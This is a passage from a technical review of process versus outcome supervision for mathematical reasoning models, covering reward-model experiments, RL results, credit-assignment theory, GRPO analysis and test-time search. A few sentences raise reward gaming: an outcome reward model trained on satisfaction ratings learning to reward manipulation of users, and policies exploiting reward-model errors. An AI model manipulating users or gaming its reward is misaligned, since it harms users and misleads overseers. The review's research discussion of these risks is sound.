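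Sound reasoning seemed to help the system identify problems it might get wrong. Uesato and colleagues let each model decline the 30% of problems on which its chosen solution scored lowest. With the PRM scoring solutions, the imitation-trained model's final-answer error fell about fivefold, from 14.1% to 2.7%. The error of the model trained on final answers fell only about threefold. The researchers suggest that a reward model's confidence estimates are more accurate when the steps are reliable, but they did not test this explanation.

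### What an outcome reward model learns

RL against the ORM cut trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%, even though the ORM was trained only on final-answer labels. This is probably because the ORM had learned to recognise good steps. On 913 human-labelled steps, its predictions matched the step labels 85% of the time and the final-answer labels only 77% of the time.

This is less strange than it sounds, because the ORM scores each step using only the text up to that point. In the problem about the bird's two homes, final-answer labels mark three correct lines as incorrect because of the mistake in the fourth. An ORM given only those three lines has no evidence of the later mistake, so it will probably score them well, as a person would. But this can't be the full explanation, because Uesato and colleagues found a similar pattern when they looked only at the last step, when the ORM had the whole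 solution as input.

"Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback" suggests that a network may find it easier to recognise a sound step than to work out the answer and compare. Reranking with an outcome reward model (ORM) reduced trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%, which supports this. Trace error covers only solutions with correct answers, so an ORM that checked only the answer could not have reduced it.

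Uesato and colleagues warn against assuming that ORMs will learn this in other subjects. In mathematics, wrong reasoning rarely leads to the right answer, so good steps are a reliable sign of a good result. But if manipulating users raised an assistant's satisfaction ratings, an ORM trained on those ratings could learn to score manipulation highly.

Later studies in mathematics have found the same effect. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) replaced the intermediate steps of some solutions with steps from unrelated ones and kept the last step. Their outcome reward models became much worse at predicting whether the answer was right, so they must have been using the intermediate steps.

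Training a policy on results can also teach it to judge steps. In *Is PRM Necessary?*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked reasoning models to find the first error in each ProcessBench solution. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.5, and QwQ-32B, a smaller model from the Qwen team, scored 83.7. The best dedicated PRM in their comparison scored 78.3, although it was more than twice the size of QwQ-32B. However, the reasoning models had the advantage of writing out an analysis first, and R1's training included some human-edited traces.

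To isolate the effect of RL, Feng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter base model on final answers and tested it during training. It became better at both solving problems and finding errors, and on GSM8K and MATH its error-finding improved faster than its problem-solving in the first 80 updates. R1 also judged solutions more accurately when it could solve the problem itself, getting 82% right compared with 69% when it couldn't. For Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary chat model, the figures were 73% and 31%.

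*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a verifier by RL to judge whether whole solutions are correct, and the verifier learns to locate wrong steps as a by-product. Good step judgements therefore don't always require step labels, at least in mathematics.

### OpenAI's experiment with competition problems

Lightman and colleagues used harder problems, from the MATH dataset, and far more human labels. A policy based on GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. The PRM and the ORM each picked their highest-scoring solution, and a program checked the final answers.

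The researchers ran a similar test on 234 questions from recent exams, with 100 solutions per question. The questions came from Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, and the AMC 10 and 12 mathematics competitions. The exams came out after OpenAI had assembled GPT-4's training data, so the model could not have memorised the questions.

| Test | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
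|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 78.2% | 72.4% | 69.6% |
| AP Calculus | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All exams | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The PRM came first on every test. The ORM did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams, and its overall lead over voting came entirely from the AMC. Each AP exam had only 45 to 60 questions, so the individual scores are imprecise.

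On MATH, the PRM's lead over the ORM grew with the number of solutions in the pool. A larger pool is more likely to contain a correct solution, but also more likely to contain a wrong one that the reward model scores too highly. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM's accuracy fell slightly as the pool grew, while the PRM's did not.

These results don't isolate the effect of the labels, because the two reward models were trained on different solutions. The PRM's training set consisted mostly of wrong solutions that an earlier PRM had scored highly. The ORM's was about ten times as large and contained 100 random solutions per problem. Training the ORM on the PRM's solutions would also have been unfair, because so few of them reached the correct answer. The researchers tried training the ORM on those solutions mixed with random ones, but this did not improve it.

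The ORM was also at a disadvantage because its final-answer labels counted solutions as correct even when they reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Such solutions may be less common in other subjects, so Lightman and colleagues wanted to know how much of the PRM's advantage would remain without them.

They therefore ran a controlled comparison with smaller models, which had used about 200 times less computing power in pretraining. Human labels would have cost too much, so the large PRM took the annotators' place. The small reward models all trained on the same solutions, between 1 and 200 per problem, with one of three kinds of label:

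- **Step labels:** the large PRM marked each step up to the first mistake.
- **Whole-solution labels:** the large PRM marked a solution correct only if every step passed.
- **Final-answer labels:** a program compared the answer with the key.

When the small reward models picked from 500 solutions, those trained on step labels did best at every dataset size, followed by those trained on whole-solution labels from the large PRM and then those trained on final-answer labels. The whole-solution labels already penalise correct answers reached through faulty reasoning, so the remaining advantage of step labels must come from showing where the mistake is. This is the best evidence in either study that step labels carry useful extra information. However, it relies on the large PRM, which had learned from hundreds of thousands of human step labels.

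The researchers used the same set-up to estimate that choosing solutions carefully makes each label 2.6 times as useful. They trained a small PRM on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 more solutions to each problem. They then built training sets in which 80% of the solutions were the most convincing ones with wrong answers and 20% were the most convincing of the rest. To get the estimate, they compared how quickly accuracy rose with the number of labels, with and without this selection. The largest selected set did slightly worse than the trend predicted, perhaps because taking 200 solutions out of 1,000 is less selective.

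### Why the two results differ

Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the amount of supervision, since they had about 80 times as many step labels as the DeepMind team. In their small-scale experiment, step labels worked better than outcome labels when the number of solutions was equal. A few solutions with step labels worked about as well as many with outcome labels, which fits the earlier result.

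The problems also differed in difficulty. Most solutions to hard problems contain a mistake, so labeling one more solution as wrong adds little information unless the label also shows where the mistake is.

Much of the apparent conflict between the two studies comes from their measuring different things. DeepMind's best-known result compares two policies, one trained by imitation and one by final-answer RL. OpenAI's compares two reward models that rank solutions from a single fixed policy. In both studies, the process reward model ranks solutions better than the outcome reward model, by 0.7 points on GSM8K in DeepMind's and 5.8 points on MATH in OpenAI's.

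Researchers seem to disagree about which method needs less data. Uesato and colleagues say outcome supervision does, because a final answer is much shorter than a worked solution. Lightman and colleagues describe Uesato's study as showing that process supervision needed less, presumably because the PRM used far fewer labelled solutions than the ORM. Both descriptions are defensible, but Lightman's leaves out that the PRM's training started from the ORM.

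OpenAI's study judged the chosen solutions only by their final answers, so it doesn't report whether the PRM's choices contained fewer wrong steps than the ORM's. The evidence on that comes from the smaller DeepMind study, where the difference was slight.

### Later comparisons

Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison with tighter controls. They trained a PRM and an ORM from the same starting network on PRM800K, OpenAI's dataset of human step labels, and had each choose among 16 solutions to each problem from GSM8K and MATH. The PRM again did better. The smaller ORM, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worse than majority voting. These results may understate what an ORM can do, since Lightman and colleagues had avoided training their ORM on PRM800K alone.

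The result changed when the verifiers wrote an analysis before giving a verdict. Both kinds improved, and the outcome verifier slightly outperformed the process verifier. In a wider test across 14 subjects, the ordinary outcome and process verifiers performed about equally well.

The PRMs did particularly badly on solutions with a wrong step but a correct answer, which made up 15% of the ProcessBench solutions. Lee and colleagues count rejecting such a solution as an error. That makes sense if the solution later corrects the mistake, but PRMs are built to reject steps like Tyrion's "2 days in a day". Any test that grades reward models by final answers will therefore penalise some correct judgements about steps.

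The RL result most favourable to step rewards comes from a very small model, with half a billion parameters. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained it on GSM8K using GRPO in *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which a program can compute). Their process reward was the share of steps whose calculations matched those in the human-written solution, with a penalty for writing too many steps.

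| Reward | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| No RL | 33.1% |
| Final answer only | 53.8% |
| 10% steps, 90% final answer | 49.3% |
| 50% steps, 50% final answer | 57.4% |
| 90% steps, 10% final answer | 61.1% |
| Steps only | 63.7% |

A ten-point gain is large, but Palandye and colleagues ran each version only once, so they cannot tell how much of it is due to chance. The step reward also used the full human solution, while the outcome reward used only its final number. The gain looks more like evidence that worked solutions help a weak model than evidence about judging steps.

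On a sample of 45 problems, 22% of the reasoning traces from the model trained on steps alone were logically valid, compared with 40% for the model trained on final answers. According to the abstract, the step reward improved the traces, but the paper's figures support that only for the version with a 10% weight on the final answer, whose traces were valid 60% of the time.

Results with learned step rewards are mixed. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* compares several, using the same policy, training data and amount of training. GRPO with final-answer rewards averaged 63.0% across a set of mathematics tests. Adding the Qwen team's PRM gave 63.3%, and adding a PRM trained in the standard supervised way gave 59.0%, below the policy's score before RL. Only the paper's own method improved substantially on GRPO.

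*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports consistent gains from a more limited use of step scores, in which the final answer still determines which solutions count as successes. Because a PRM can give high scores to fluent solutions that end in a wrong answer, the method adjusts the scores of wrong-answer solutions to remove this bias. The adjusted scores can rank one wrong solution above another without rewarding wrong solutions in general. The method also gives less weight to unstable step scores.

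In the largest of these comparisons, *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined token use across 1,668 training runs on six small models. Some runs tested step rewards computed from rollouts. For these, they cut each solution at five points, sampled four continuations from each point, and rewarded each segment for raising the success rate. On MATH problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than one trained with ordinary GRPO for the same number of updates.

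But the continuations made up 91% of the text the model generated. With the same amount of generated text, ordinary GRPO could make 584 updates instead of 50, and it finished 14.3 points ahead. With the same training time, it finished 7.8 points ahead. Using one continuation per cut narrowed these gaps to 6.8 and 2.2 points.

These rewards apply outcome supervision to each step, so the experiment doesn't test human judgements of steps. A trained PRM also avoids most of the computation, because it can score a solution in one pass. Still, the study is a good reason to distrust comparisons that measure training only by the number of updates. Singh and colleagues found that doubling the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, raised ordinary GRPO's accuracy by 1.9 points on one model. A gain of a point or two from step rewards could therefore reflect a poorly tuned baseline.

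Leading models now solve nearly all the problems in GSM8K and MATH, and even in the harder AIME. Researchers can still use the older tests to compare small models, but a gain from 54% to 64% in a tiny model is weak evidence of how step labels would affect a leading one.

### Was the alignment tax negative?

Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, because it is safer than outcome supervision and also performs better. OpenAI repeated the claim in its announcement, with the qualification "at least in the math domain", and hoped the result would encourage developers to adopt process supervision. Both said nobody knew how far the result would generalise.

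The PRM's lead in choosing solutions was evidence that process supervision improves performance, but the case for its greater safety rested only on the argument that it rewards reasoning people endorse. The experiments measured only capability, not whether any model became more honest, easier to oversee or less likely to game its reward.

The safety argument for step labels is about training a policy on step rewards. The experiments instead used a reward model to pick the best of 1,860 finished solutions, which doesn't change how the policy reasons. Someone who already accepts the safety argument only needs to know whether the safer method performs worse, but the experiments measured performance for a different use of step labels.

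The claim that step labels beat final-answer labels has held up reasonably well for reward models that rank short mathematical solutions. Lee and colleagues reproduced the PRM's advantage, though not for verifiers that write an analysis first. The claim has done much worse as a prediction about training. DeepSeek-R1 matched o1 in mathematics without a PRM, and results from the controlled RL experiments range from a large gain in a tiny model to a clear loss.

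R1's success doesn't prove that process supervision hurts performance, because nobody has published a comparable model trained with equally good step labels. But R1's success removed the commercial incentive to use process supervision that OpenAI was counting on. Where a program can check the answers, the main arguments for process supervision in mathematics are now the quality of the reasoning and safety.

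## Is step feedback needed to learn which steps were good?

A reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens (words or word fragments) and then receive a reward that depends only on whether its final answer was right. That reward doesn't show which steps helped. Working this out is called the credit assignment problem, and step labels are one solution. The alternative is to train on many attempts, because good steps should appear more often in successful solutions than in failed ones.

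The mixed results of training with step rewards could mean that final answers contain too little information about which steps were good, or that training uses that information badly. Since 2025, theorists have proved when final answers contain enough information and when they don't.

### Value, Q-function and advantage

The theorems use three quantities, all defined for a particular policy:

- The value V(s) is the expected total reward from a partial solution s if the policy finishes it.
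- The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected total reward if the next step is a and the policy then finishes.
- The advantage is the difference between them: A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

If the only reward is 1 for a right answer, the value is the chance of success. Suppose a policy solves a problem half the time, and one of its solutions goes like this:

| Step | V before the step | Q | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
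| Sets up the right equation | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| Makes a slip | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Corrects the slip and answers correctly | 0.4 | 1.0 | +0.6 |

The advantages add up to 0.5, which is the final reward of 1 minus the starting value of 0.5. The sum always equals this difference when the rewards come only from the final answer, because each step's Q is the next step's starting value, so the intermediate values cancel. The three Q-values add up to 2.2, which doesn't correspond to anything useful.

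### Turning results into step rewards

Developers can estimate these quantities from rollouts and use them as step rewards, without human labels. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proved that if the step reward is the advantage function of any fixed policy, even a bad one, then the policy that collects the most step reward also collects the most true reward. This is because of the cancellation shown in the table: a solution's advantages add up to its true reward minus the starting value, which is the same for every solution to that problem.

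A Q-function can favour the wrong policy. In one example, an agent goes left or right, which earns nothing, and then opens one of two boxes. The left boxes contain rewards of 1 and 0, and the right boxes contain 2/3 and 1/2. The Q-values and advantages come from a poor policy that goes left and always opens the worse box.

| Path | True reward | Total Q | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, better box | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
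| Left, worse box | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Right, better box | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| Right, worse box | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

An agent that maximises total Q goes right and ends up with 2/3 instead of 1, because it is rewarded once for being near a good box and again for opening it. In written reasoning, the same double counting would reward padding. An empty step in a solution with an 80% chance of success adds 0.8 to total Q, even though its advantage is zero.

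Jia and colleagues therefore call the common use of approximate Q-functions as rewards "theoretically incorrect". Their objection applies to training that adds up the step scores but not to ranking finished solutions by their last score.

According to *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), step rewards preserve the best behaviour if every action that maximises expected cumulative step reward also maximises the expected outcome. Potential-based shaping, an older technique, meets this condition. It keeps the outcome reward and adds the change in some measure of progress at each step. The measure returns to zero at the end, so the additions sum to a constant whatever measure is used. Advantages work in the same way, with the chance of success as the measure of progress.

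Two rewards with the same optimal policy can still differ greatly in how quickly a model learns from them. If the policy that generates the rollouts never solves the problem, every value is zero, and so is the advantage of every step before the answer. The step reward is then the same as the outcome reward.

### Fitting step rewards to totals

Estimating advantages requires new rollouts from the middle of a solution. The main theorem of Jia and colleagues covers a case where this is impossible, because the developer has only a fixed set of finished solutions and a total reward for each. It assumes that each total is the sum of hidden rewards for the individual steps. The method has four stages:

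1. Split the solutions into two halves.
2. Using the first half, take a set of candidate reward functions and find the one whose step scores add up most closely to the recorded totals. "Most closely" means the smallest sum of squared differences.
3. Use that function to score every step in the second half.
4. Run any RL algorithm designed for step rewards on the scored solutions.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted rewards satisfy this bound for every policy π:

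| J_fitted(π) − J(π) | ≲ H^(3/2) × √( C log(|R|/δ) / n )

- J(π) is the policy's true expected total reward, and J_fitted(π) is the estimate from the fitted rewards.
- H is the number of steps in a solution.
- C measures how well the data cover what π does.
- |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one.
- δ is the allowed chance that the bound fails.
- n is the number of solutions in the data.
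- The sign ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor".

Using four times as many solutions halves the error. If solutions become twice as long, reaching the same accuracy takes eight times as many, provided C stays the same. This growth is steep, but much slower than doubling with every extra step.

C is the largest ratio between how often π takes a particular step in a particular state and how often the policy that produced the data did. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options each, and the data come from random choices. A policy that always picks the first option follows a sequence that appears in about one in a million solutions (1 in 2^20), so a bound based on whole sequences would require an enormous amount of data. But each option appears in half the solutions at each step, so C is only 2 if earlier choices don't affect the state.

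Covering single steps is enough, which is surprising because errors can cancel within a solution. The fitted function might overrate an early step by 0.3 and underrate a later one by 0.3, and the total would still match. But the total would be wrong for a new policy that combined the early step with a different ending.

The proof rules this out for states that appear often in the data. What happens after a state depends only on that state, so the data pair different beginnings (the steps before it) with different endings (the steps after it). If the errors in the beginnings differed much, some of the totals would not match. All the beginnings must therefore have about the same error, and all the endings roughly the opposite error. As a result, the total is also nearly right when a new policy joins a beginning and an ending from the data.

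The theorem therefore guarantees a good estimate of each policy's total reward, but not correct scores for individual steps, so the errors of +0.3 and −0.3 can remain. Final results can be enough to find a good policy without revealing which of its steps were good.

Jia and colleagues conclude that any gap between outcome and process supervision probably comes from the algorithms rather than a lack of information. They acknowledge an important limit for language models. When a model writes token by token, the state is usually all the text so far, so two solutions share a state only if they are identical up to that point. C then becomes about as large as the ratio for whole sequences. The theorem is much more useful in settings such as robotics, where different routes can lead to the same position.

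Ren and Xie (2026) showed in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that learning from total rewards instead of step rewards takes H times as many solutions. If each step is worth up to 1, getting within ε of the best policy takes about H⁴C/ε² solutions, ignoring logarithmic factors, and they proved that no algorithm can do substantially better. Their hard example has only two actions and no randomness in how the state changes, so the extra factor of H comes entirely from compressing the step rewards into one number.

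### When results hide the steps

These guarantees fail if the result isn't a sum. Many tasks succeed only if every step is right, so the result is the product of the step results. Ren and Xie proved that learning from such results can take on the order of 2^H solutions, even when C is small.

Suppose a combination lock has 20 dials with two positions each and opens only when all of them are right. Random attempts will open it about once in a million tries. If each dial clicked when it was right, a few tries would be enough. A mathematical proof is similar because one invalid step can ruin it. However, a trained language model doesn't guess at random and may already get most of the steps right.

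Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, points out that adding up step rewards is also a poor guide to success on such tasks. A model that gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time averages 99 points out of 100, but produces a fully correct solution only 37% of the time.

Even when the total reward is the sum of the step rewards, it can fail to show which steps were good. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied agents that gather their own data. They first proved that, if some distribution of data could cover everything the agent might do, learning from totals takes at most about H times as many attempts as learning from step rewards, where H is the number of steps in an attempt.

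The agent has to explore carefully, though. Suppose the true reward is 0.20 for the first step, and the second step offers option A, worth 0.20, or option B, worth 0.19. An agent that has tried only B has always received a total of 0.39. That total fits the true rewards, but it fits equally well with a reward of 0 for the first step, 0.38 for A and 0.39 for B. An agent that settles on these false rewards may never try A, the better option. The algorithm of Chen and colleagues avoids this by fitting the rewards and the value function together, favoring optimistic explanations.

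They then constructed a two-step task in which learning from totals is exponentially harder. The agent has to guess a hidden direction in a space with d dimensions. Let m be the match between the guess and the hidden direction, which is 1 for a perfect guess and at most 2/3 for any other guess the task allows. The average rewards are:

first reward = ( max(0, m − 2/3) + m + 1 ) / 3

second reward = (1 − m) / 3

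| Match m | First reward | Second reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.778 | 0 | 0.778 |

An agent that sees both rewards can tell how close each guess is, and needs only about d²/ε² attempts to get within ε of the best result. If it sees only the total, every wrong guess gives the same average total, because the second reward cancels the useful part of the first. The agent then has to try the directions one by one, and the number of directions grows exponentially with d.

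The coverage assumption fails because each guess leads to a different second state, which creates exponentially many states, too many for any manageable dataset to cover. Step rewards avoid this problem because they follow a simple linear pattern, so the agent can generalise from a few guesses to the rest. Adding the rewards together cancels out the pattern. This exact cancellation is contrived, but an exponential number of states is normal for written text.

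Emadi reaches a similar conclusion by treating a solution as a chain in which each later step blurs the effect of earlier ones. A good early step may come before a blunder, and a bad one before a correction. If a fraction η of the signal survives each step, the final result can reveal the quality of steps only up to a certain distance from the end:

critical horizon ≈ log(n × signal strength) / log(1/η)

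With 10,000 solutions, a signal strength of 0.2 and η = 0.85, the limit is about 47 steps. Ten times as many solutions would raise it by only 14 steps. Emadi reduces the number of states by grouping texts that mean the same thing, such as "x = 5" and "x equals 5". The equivalence theorem still doesn't cover the model, because C grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

Emadi concludes that long chains need checks on intermediate steps. This follows if the goal is to know which steps were good. A developer who cares only about final answers has less need for these checks, because a step whose effect has faded by the end makes little difference to the answer.

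### Learning from complete solutions

Other theorems compare learning from complete written solutions with learning from final answers alone. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) models an expert who follows an unknown rule that picks the next token from the text so far. The expert applies the rule T times, and the last token is the answer. The learner sees either all T tokens or only the answer, and is tested on predicting the answers to new questions.

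If the learner sees whole chains, the number of examples it needs doesn't depend on the chain length T. This holds for every set of possible rules with a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible the set is. Earlier work had shown only that this number grows no faster than the logarithm of T. If the learner sees only answers, the number can stay constant, grow in proportion to T, or grow at almost any rate in between, depending on the set of rules. In the worst case, a chain 1,000 times as long could require roughly 1,000 times as many examples.

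Language models choose tokens at random, so a written solution shows only one of the many paths the expert might have taken. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) extends the comparison to this case. For chains of M tokens, learning from answers to within an error of ε takes at most about M/ε times as many examples as learning from chains to a somewhat higher accuracy.

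They also studied a simple rule that computes the probability of the next token from the last d tokens. For chains of length d², learning the rule takes about d/ε complete chains or d²/ε answers. The difference in computing time may matter more, because an efficient algorithm can learn the rule from chains. Under the standard assumption that a problem called learning parity with noise is hard, no efficient algorithm can learn it from answers alone for all chain lengths up to d.

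These results are about demonstrations, so they aren't direct evidence for step rewards. The learner gets chains written by the expert, which show it what to write next, and never has its own steps marked. A step reward only shows how good the learner's own attempt was, so the learner may still have to search through many bad steps to find a good one.

The theorems therefore support training on worked solutions, as in DeepMind's imitation experiments with GSM8K, but they don't show that a process reward model would save as much data. Their target is the expert's rule, so they also don't address DeepSeek's argument that RL can find better reasoning than people have demonstrated.

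### The step reward inside GRPO

GRPO, which DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero, appears to ignore steps altogether. Within each group of answers to the same problem, it gives answer i this advantage:

aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training then applies aᵢ to every token of the answer. The group's mean reward estimates the value at the start, so GRPO doesn't need a separate value network. If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from their rewards.

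Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, proved that this procedure gives separate credit to any text that several answers share. Suppose four answers have rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the first three answers begin with the same words, training pushes the probability of that opening up twice and down once. The average push is:

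(1 + 1 − 1) / 3 = +1/3

Now treat the opening as a step and score it by its success rate, which is 2/3 because two of the three answers that begin with it are right. GRPO's formula gives the same result:

(2/3 − 1/2) / (1/2) = +1/3

GRPO therefore trains the opening exactly as if a process reward model had scored it by its success rate. The same is true wherever answers branch later. The proof assumes that every token in the group has equal weight and that the model makes one update per batch, both common settings.

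Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems to measure how often answers share an opening. With six answers per group, at least two shared an opening in 99.8% of the 6,700 groups. With 36 answers per group, this happened in all 1,100 groups. But a shared opening can be as short as one token. The shared portion grew during training as the answers became more alike, but text that appears in only one answer still gets credit based only on the final result. The hidden score is also a very rough estimate when only two or three answers share an opening.

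This view of GRPO also revealed a flaw. Take six answers with rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0, 0 and 0.5, and suppose the third, fourth and fifth share an opening. Those three have an average reward of 0.33, below the group's average of 0.42, so training makes the opening less likely even though it led to the best answer. Because three answers contain the opening, the effect is also three times as strong as it would be for text that appears once.

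Their modified version, λ-GRPO, divides each token's contribution by the number of answers that share it. This weakens the push but doesn't reverse it. Sullivan and Koller tested it on two small models, with and without a penalty for drifting from the original model. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests improved in three of the four comparisons. The largest gain was from 48.4% to 55.8%, in a setting where ordinary GRPO had made the model worse than it was before training. All four λ-GRPO models reached a higher peak on the validation problems, in less than half as many updates on average.

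### From information to learning

A theorem about information shows what a learner could work out from the data, but not whether ordinary training will lead it to do so. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) examines what training does in a very simple transformer. The model gets a starting point and the scrambled links of two separate chains, and has to name the last point of the chain that contains the starting point. It can write intermediate points, but its reward depends only on its final answer.

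Basic RL provably teaches the model to follow the chain one link at a time, as long as enough training problems start near the end. The model can then solve longer problems too. Without those easy problems, learning becomes infeasible as the chains get longer, and even an exponentially long training run leaves the model almost unchanged. In this task, a good mix of problems makes step feedback unnecessary.

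Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that a model can earn almost the full reward even if it wanders back and forth along the right chain, so the reward alone doesn't explain why the model learns the direct route. Training favoured that route in this case, but it might not with a different task or network.

Noise is another obstacle. Rollouts from the same point often succeed or fail together, so each extra one adds less information. Emadi calculates that if the correlation between them is 0.1, no number of rollouts gives more information than 10 independent ones.

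Failures can also be hard to trace to a particular step. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* tested models trained to judge only whether an agent's whole attempt succeeded. Two reasoning models became 4.5 and 5.4 percentage points better at finding the first wrong step, and a model without extended reasoning improved by 2.5 points. The gains were smaller than in mathematics, partly because an agent can fail by leaving out a necessary action, which may leave no clearly wrong step to find.

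The equivalence theorems also define a good step as one that contributes to the total reward. If the only reward is for a correct final answer, a model won't learn from any amount of outcome data to avoid unsound steps that don't harm the answer, such as Tyrion's "2 days in a day", which has an advantage close to zero.

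## Do step scores help a model search for answers?

Developers can use step scores without training the policy. A process reward model (PRM) can rank the policy's finished solutions or steer the policy while it writes them. The PRM is worth using only if it beats majority voting, which uses less compute and picks the most common answer.

### Ways to choose an answer

Majority voting needs no reward model. Reranking, or best-of-N, keeps the highest-scoring of N solutions. Weighted voting combines the two by adding the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer and choosing the answer with the largest total.

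The three methods can disagree. Suppose six solutions to a problem reach three different answers:

| Answer | Scores of its solutions | Votes | Highest score | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 14 | 0.8, 0.7 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Majority voting chooses 18, best-of-N chooses 12 and weighted voting chooses 14. All three require the policy to write N solutions, and scoring them adds little compute if the reward model outputs a number immediately. Uesato and colleagues found that weighted voting reduced final-answer error by about one point compared with taking the highest-scoring solution, while Lightman and colleagues saw no noticeable gain from it.

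Beam search uses the PRM earlier, to drop weak solutions before the policy finishes them. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, used this version:

1. Sample N first steps.
2. Score them with the PRM and keep the best N/M.
3. Sample M next steps from each survivor, which brings the number of partial solutions back to N.
4. Repeat stages 2 and 3 until the solutions are finished, then choose an answer by weighted voting.

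If N is 64 and M is 4, the search keeps 16 partial solutions each round. The policy writes about as much text as it would for 64 complete solutions. Lookahead search takes more computation because the policy writes k further steps before the PRM scores each candidate. This is equivalent to generating N(k + 1) solutions, or 256 if N is 64 and k is 3.

Monte Carlo tree search keeps a tree of partial solutions. It repeatedly picks a promising branch, adds a step, has the policy finish the solution, and uses the final score to update its estimates for that branch.

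Dropping bad partial solutions early should save computation, but the PRM has to judge them correctly. In early experiments, Uesato and colleagues tried choosing the best candidate after every step. Final-answer error was one to two points higher than when they chose among 96 complete solutions.

### Difficulty and budget

Snell and colleagues compared these methods on MATH problems, using a PaLM 2 model and up to 256 solutions per problem. They first tried a PRM trained on OpenAI's human step labels, but its errors were easy to exploit, even with best-of-N. They suspected this was because the labelled solutions came from GPT-4 and differed from PaLM 2's, so they trained a PRM on PaLM 2 rollouts instead.

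Beam search clearly beat best-of-N (with weighted voting) at small compute budgets, but often fell behind it at large ones. Lookahead search generally did worst with the same compute budget.

The best method also depended on difficulty, which the researchers measured by how often the policy solved each problem. On the easiest two-fifths of problems, beam search became less accurate as the budget grew. On the next two-fifths, it consistently beat best-of-N, probably because the policy rarely found a correct solution without guidance. No method made much progress on the hardest fifth.

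Choosing the best method for each difficulty level nearly matched best-of-N with as few as a quarter of the solutions, for example 16 instead of 64. However, the researchers estimated each problem's difficulty from 2,048 solutions and did not count these in the comparison. A developer would need to estimate difficulty with much less computation to benefit.

### Rewarding progress

A PRM trained on rollouts can score a bad step higher than a good one because the bad step follows a better beginning. Suppose one partial solution's chance of success falls from 60% to 55% after its latest step, while another's rises from 20% to 40%. If beam search can keep only one, it keeps the first, even though its latest step made success less likely.

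Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, address this by adding a term for the progress that each step makes:

score = Q(step) for the policy + α × A(step) for the prover

Q is the chance of success after the step, A is the step's advantage, and α sets the weight of the second term. The prover is a separate policy whose rollouts measure progress.

A weak policy is a poor judge of its own progress, because it nearly always fails both before and after a step. A very strong prover doesn't help either, since it can succeed from almost anywhere. Setlur and colleagues therefore looked for something in between. One option is to give the policy K attempts and count the prover as successful if any of them is right. If the policy succeeds with probability q, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. For a step that raises q from 0.1 to 0.3, the prover's chances are:

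| Attempts K | Before the step | After the step | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

In their experiments with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, K = 4 worked better than 2 or 32. The prover can be weaker than the policy. For a 27-billion-parameter policy, a 9-billion-parameter prover worked better than using the larger model as its own prover. Their theory explains this, since a prover is useful if it separates the policy's good steps from its bad ones and its ranking doesn't conflict too much with the policy's own.

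On MATH, beam search with these scores was 8–10% more accurate than best-of-N with an outcome reward model (ORM). It was also 1.5 to 5 times as efficient according to the paper's abstract, or 5 to 10 times according to its results section. This comparison changes both the scorer and the search method. When the researchers used the new scores only to rerank complete solutions from the 9-billion-parameter model, they gained about 4% over the ORM, so search probably accounts for much of the rest.

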